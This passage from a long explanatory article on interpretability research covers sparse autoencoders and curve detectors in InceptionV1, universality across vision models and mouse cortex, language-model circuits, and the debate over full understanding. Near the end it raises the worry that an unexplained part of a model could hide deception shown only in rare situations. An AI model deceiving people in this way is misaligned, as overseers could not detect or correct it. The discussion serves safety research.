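Each d is a feature's direction, and its f is how strongly that feature is present. There are more directions than neurons. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), which encourages only a few features to be active at a time. In the example above, a car would ideally get its own direction, (1, 1), although no neuron detects only cars.

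Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on all five layers of early vision. The one for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are, and had eight times as many features as neurons. Some of its features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to drawn curves at angles between those detectors' angles. The layer therefore also represented these intermediate angles, spread over neurons that were not recognizable as detectors for them.

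The double-curve neuron 359 split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This supports the idea that neuron 359 combines two separate features, but it also means the features a researcher finds depend partly on λ.

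Gorton presented these results, like the decomposition of neuron 44 in conv2d1, as examples rather than a systematic survey. They show that studying neurons one at a time misses some features, but not how many.

To save computing power, Gorton trained autoencoders on only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suits it best. The later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that many features span more than one branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated in a single branch, so the finding of new curve detectors still holds, but single-branch autoencoders miss part of what the layer represents.

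### Whether the families are real

If the features of a layer are not its neurons, the hand-made families might be an accident of looking at neurons. Gorton's group crosscoder, which recovered most of the mixed3b families, is the best evidence against this. From the activations for one image, it has to predict those for 32 versions of that image, 16 of them mirrored, so each feature comes with a record of how it changes as the image turns. The similarity of features i and j is their best match over all rotations and reflections g:

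similarity(i, j) = max over g of cos(feature i, g applied to feature j)

Here cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The method also automatically recovered the different symmetries of lines and curves.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gave much less distinct families. But Gorton compared its features by plain cosine similarity, without trying rotations, so some of the difference may come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder. Gorton also mapped the families with UMAP, which places similar items near each other and can make groups look more separate than they are. Within one group, "divots and corners", the features ranged continuously from angular to curved. So the families probably reflect real structure in the layer, although the borders between neighboring shapes may be arbitrary.

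### One curve feature instead of many

The ten curve detectors divide the circle of angles into coarse pieces, and a sparse autoencoder divides it into finer ones. In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Thomas Fel, Cammarata and colleagues argue that the coarse and fine pieces are all fragments of a single feature. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces each direction with a block of several directions. It selects the few blocks with the strongest total activation and lets the values within them vary freely. A block's total activation shows whether a feature such as "curve" is present, and the values within the block show which curve it is.

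The researchers first tried the method on artificial data built from circles, spheres and other known shapes. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data matched the method's assumptions, so this test shows that the method works on features with such shapes, but not that InceptionV1 has such features.

In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every angle. As the angle θ of a curve goes through a full circle, the block's output m(θ) traces a closed loop, which is a sum of simpler loops called harmonics:

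m(θ) = c + (a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ) + (a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ) + (a₃ cos 3θ + b₃ sin 3θ) + …

Here c and each a and b are lists of 16 numbers. The first harmonic completes one cycle per full turn of the curve, so it distinguishes all angles. The second completes two cycles, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180°. The third repeats every 120°. These three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, respectively.

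A sum of harmonics can describe any loop, even pure noise, so Fel's team ran a control. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and fed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held 0.04% each, several hundred times less than in the real data.

This rules out noise, but noise is a weak alternative because it spreads its variance evenly over hundreds of harmonics, while any smooth response concentrates it in the first few. An ordinary neuron that computes ReLU(cos θ), and so fires for half of all angles, has about 84% of its variance in the first harmonic and 15% in the second, simply because the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave. A neuron that fires for a narrower range of angles has more of its variance in higher harmonics. Ten such neurons in a ring could therefore produce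 the same kind of result as the block, so the harmonics may be another description of the curve detectors rather than a more basic structure underlying them.

The same problem affects the suggestion that neurons detect the second harmonic if they respond both to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. Any response that repeats every half turn contains only even harmonics, so the suggestion restates the observation without explaining it.

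Fel's team also argue that the division into many curve detectors results from the wrong assumptions about features. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every active direction, so it can describe a circle with the smallest penalty by assigning a separate direction to each short stretch. This explains Gorton's features well, but it explains the ten neurons poorly because they are part of the network. InceptionV1 applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, and the next layer has separate weights for each.

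The measurements from 2020 still hold. The ten neurons respond to curves at their own angles, and curve detectors in earlier layers excite or inhibit them in the pattern that Olah's team described. But the later results rule out the claim that these neurons cover every angle and the hope that neurons alone would give a complete list of the layer's features. A block that holds every angle of a curve would also not fit the definition of a feature in *Zoom In* as a single direction. It is still unknown whether InceptionV1 uses the block as a unit, because Fel's team only measured the block's activity and did not change it to see how the later layers would respond.

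## Whether the findings hold in other networks, in brains and in larger models

The third claim in *Zoom In* is universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If this is true, the neuron families in InceptionV1 could be the start of what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise, researchers have to start again with each network, and the findings from months of work on curve detectors apply only to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

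### Other vision networks

In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a set of photographs labeled by scene rather than by object. They wanted a stricter test than showing that neurons in two networks respond alike, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same pictures. Researchers would need to work out what a neuron detects in each network, then show that the same pattern of weights produces it.

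*High-Low Frequency Detectors* provides some evidence that the findings hold in other networks. Schubert's team found the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, each time as single neurons in a family that covers all angles. They also factored the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and got a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group with nearly opposite spatial patterns, as in InceptionV1. InceptionV1 passes these connections through a bottleneck, which might have made the two groups look tidier than they are. Finding the groups in networks without a bottleneck removes that doubt.

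The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. But AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so a shift of one layer would change its figure by about 12 percentage points. And all of these networks are convolutional, so the similarity might come from the architecture.

Vision transformers are a better check because their architecture is different. They cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between any of them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a family of curve detectors in the second layer of one such network. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they span the range of angles. The network also has families of features that respond to a certain row, column or patch of the image, whatever it contains. These would be of little use in a convolutional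 layer, which applies the same weights everywhere.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared features automatically. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text; and a ViT that learned to classify ImageNet. At each step the method encodes one model's activations as a short list of active concepts, then has to reconstruct the activations of all three models from that list. To see whether a concept belongs to all three, the researchers computed

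H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

where each p is one model's share of the concept's activations. H is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if only one model uses the concept. If two models use it equally and the third never does, H is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The results had peaks at 1 and at about 0.6, and over 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts were at the top one. The shared concepts include curves, crosses and colors.

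A high H shows only that the models use a concept equally often, possibly on different pictures. Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a concept was active in all three models at the same place. This was true of 27% to 34% of activations, depending on the model, and of 50% to 80% for the hundred or so most important concepts. The training also favors shared concepts, because a concept that helps reconstruct the activations of three models reduces the error more than one that helps with a single model. Only 23% to 38% of the concepts closely matched one found by a separate autoencoder trained on a single model. DINOv2 had features for perspective and depth that the other models lacked.

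*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) makes a larger comparison, of 162 vision models. It reduces each model to 50 dimensions, scores how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models, and finds an interpretable set that they share. It compares dimensions because individual neurons have no fixed counterparts from one model to the next. This is good evidence that the models share features, but it doesn't show whether they share circuits. The best evidence for shared circuits is still the weights of the high-low frequency detectors in a few convolutional networks.

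### Whether InceptionV1 is unusually easy to read

Even if other networks have the same features, their neurons could be harder to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test that Borowski's team had used on InceptionV1, with more than 1,900 people and neurons from nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and two were trained on 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which the study calls GoogLeNet. When the reference images were photographs, people scored around 80% on all of them.

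That score depends on extreme test images. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with images from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations instead of the very top, scores dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations they fell almost to chance. People can recognize what activates a neuron most strongly without being able to predict its ordinary behavior. Olah's team similarly found the curve detectors' weaker activations hardest to explain.

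The researchers then replaced the human participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used it in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* to score more than 70 million neurons in 835 models, and InceptionV1 ranked first. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference came from each model's worst neurons, since the best ones scored about 0.95 in nearly every model.

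One experiment suggests a reason for the link with accuracy. As a ResNet-50 trained, the score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell while accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect networks first learn simple detectors for colors and shapes, then replace them with more complex ones that people find harder to describe.

InceptionV1's first place is less secure than it looks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* includes a control that replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of each neuron's range. Participants should then have had to guess, but they were still right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out the wrong answer. The transformer ranked above the ResNet once scores were compared with these baselines. The study did not measure a baseline for InceptionV1, and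 the automatic score imitates the same flawed task.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares six vision transformers on two new tasks, in which people point to where a feature fires or describe it in words. On the pointing task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labeled images scored 86, compared with 71 for DINOv2 and about 80 for its successor, DINOv3. The newer general-purpose models were harder to interpret, even with sparse autoencoders to separate mixed meanings. Accuracy on other tasks didn't explain the gap. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to interpret, which favors the kind of early, local detectors that Olah's team began with.

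InceptionV1 is probably somewhat easier to interpret than most networks, but not an outlier. The human tests leave out most of what made its early layers readable. They sampled only the outputs of its mixed layers, so they covered mixed3a and mixed3b but not the three layers before them, and participants never saw the weights.

### Neurons in mice and monkeys

Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature that biologists then found in a brain, it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate for such a feature. Six years later, a team at Baylor College of Medicine, Stanford and other institutions found something similar in mice.

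For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

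They used the network to synthesize the image that should excite a neuron most, then 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% of the maximum or higher. These images resemble the varied feature visualizations that Olah's team made for InceptionV1, but here the researchers could check the predictions in the animal by showing the images to the same mice the next day. Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, a little below the prediction.

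For many neurons, one part of the images always contained the same pattern, while the other could be any piece of a certain texture. When Ding and colleagues built new images this way, the neurons responded at 86% of the level for the original varied images, compared with 31% for images made from texture alone. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. The network also predicted that nearly all the neurons would prefer images with a boundary to uniform stripes, and that a difference in spatial frequency would matter more often than a difference in angle.

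Ding and colleagues say that these cells closely parallel InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, and cite the article by Schubert's team. But high frequency on one side and low on the other is only a tendency of the mouse cells, whereas it is nearly a full description of what the InceptionV1 units detect. The particular pattern on each side makes little difference to InceptionV1's detectors. It matters more to a mouse cell, whose response fell to 55% when random pieces of photographs replaced the fixed pattern, and to 74% when the texture came from another neuron's images. Frequency by itself predicts little of a mouse cell's response. In natural images, the typical correlation between a cell's predicted response and the frequency in its fixed part was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

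The finding also falls short of the test in *Zoom In* because the researchers made the images from a model of mouse neurons instead of looking for a detector already found in InceptionV1. The two lines of work were not fully independent either, since Sophia Sanborn, whom *Zoom In* thanks for discussions about neuroscience, co-wrote the mouse study. But the method did not assume that this kind of cell existed. It made images of whatever each neuron preferred, and the two-part structure persisted when the researchers changed the model's architecture and the way they synthesized images. The finding is therefore moderate evidence that brains and image classifiers arrive at similar ways of finding boundaries.

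The team examined wiring in a reconstruction of one mouse's synapses and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. The average increase was 0.16 on the team's scale for connected pairs and 0.14 for neighboring pairs without a synapse. The result fits the old idea that complex cells combine simple ones, but it doesn't show whether a two-part cell draws on separate high- and low-frequency groups, so it is not yet evidence of a shared circuit.

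Work on monkeys suggests a similarity at an earlier stage. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, modeled neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, and compressed the models until they had about 5,000 times fewer parameters with no loss of accuracy. The compact models had similar filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how later layers combined them. InceptionV1 also builds many shapes from a shared set of edges and lines. But the compact models only predict V4 responses, and the monkey's brain may produce those responses in a different way.

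### From image classifiers to language models

An early objection to *Zoom In* concerned residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. A network like this with a hundred or more layers might refine its data so gradually that a person couldn't interpret any single step as "these curves make a circle". The high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50 are partial evidence against this objection, since they are single neurons with the expected weights. However, they are in early layers, and an interpretable neuron may still add only a little to the total.

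The objection matters more for language models, because transformers are residual networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), including Olah, made the running total part of the explanation, as a channel that each attention head reads from and writes to. They multiplied weight matrices together to see which heads affect which. In models with two attention layers they found "induction heads". If a text contains "mixed salad" and later "mixed", an induction head finds the earlier "mixed" and raises the probability that "salad" comes next. This work continued the 2020 program of reading circuits from weights, but the models had no neurons of the kind found in InceptionV1.

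Researchers studying language models soon stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were far easier to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, too many for anyone to look at each in turn, as Olah had done with InceptionV1. The list was also incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

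In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute and drew "attribution graphs" showing which features affected which others for a given prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, it answered "Sacramento". *Zoom In* had called for this kind of test, in which researchers predict the effect of an edit.

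The attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas the weights in the 2020 circuits describe what a curve detector does with every image. The graphs treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to particular words.

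Universality also means something different in language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small language models that differ only in their random starting weights, and argues that they learn the same features up to a rotation. The same feature can point in a different direction in each model, but a single rotation aligns the two sets. The running total that a transformer's layers add to has no fixed axes, so its features can rotate more freely than those in InceptionV1, which applies ReLU to each neuron separately. Some rotation will align any two sets of perpendicular directions, so the matched features must also respond to the same text to count as the same. If the argument is right, researchers could reuse a catalog of features across language models, but would have to translate the weights for each one.

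### The dispute over full understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an ambitious target that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan, which would have to catch the problems that matter but would not require an account of every neuron.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behavior doesn't reduce to a few mechanisms that a person can follow. A model may take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough to understand would have to omit nearly all of it. They prefer to study and control patterns across a whole layer, without first breaking it into parts.

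Whether the findings hold in larger models depends mainly on how much those models can be compressed, and InceptionV1 is an easy case. Symmetry greatly simplifies its curve circuit, but facts about London boroughs have no such symmetry, so a model has to store each one. General procedures such as induction compress well because one head works for any pair of words. Researchers can therefore probably explain many of a large model's methods without ever producing a readable list of all the facts it stores.

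A gap in the explanation matters more for safety than for science. Readers of *Zoom In* worried from the start that people might explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained something important, such as deception. One suggested response was to rebuild the network from the explained part and measure how much worse it performs. That would show whether the unexplained part matters on average, but if a model deceives people only in rare situations, the rebuilt version could lose the deception and still score just as well.

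Neel Nanda, who helped write the first transformer circuits paper, later favored more modest aims. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests of a kind not seen in training. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would judge its work by progress on concrete tasks.

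*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two measures that suit this approach. One is how much more often people predict a model's behavior correctly with an explanation than without it. The other is how much more often they fix an error. In the occlusion experiment on InceptionV1, feature visualizations raised the rate of correct predictions by only about 7 percentage points. Explanations of whole circuits might do better, but the curve detector studies never tested them this way.

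Researchers can also keep the ambitious goal and change the model instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the right kind of mark, they could isolate a tiny circuit and confirm that the model could not do the task without it. These models take far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method is impractical for building a leading model. Zimmermann and colleagues had already concluded from vision networks that interpretability does not improve by itself as models grow, and that developers who want it will have to train for it.
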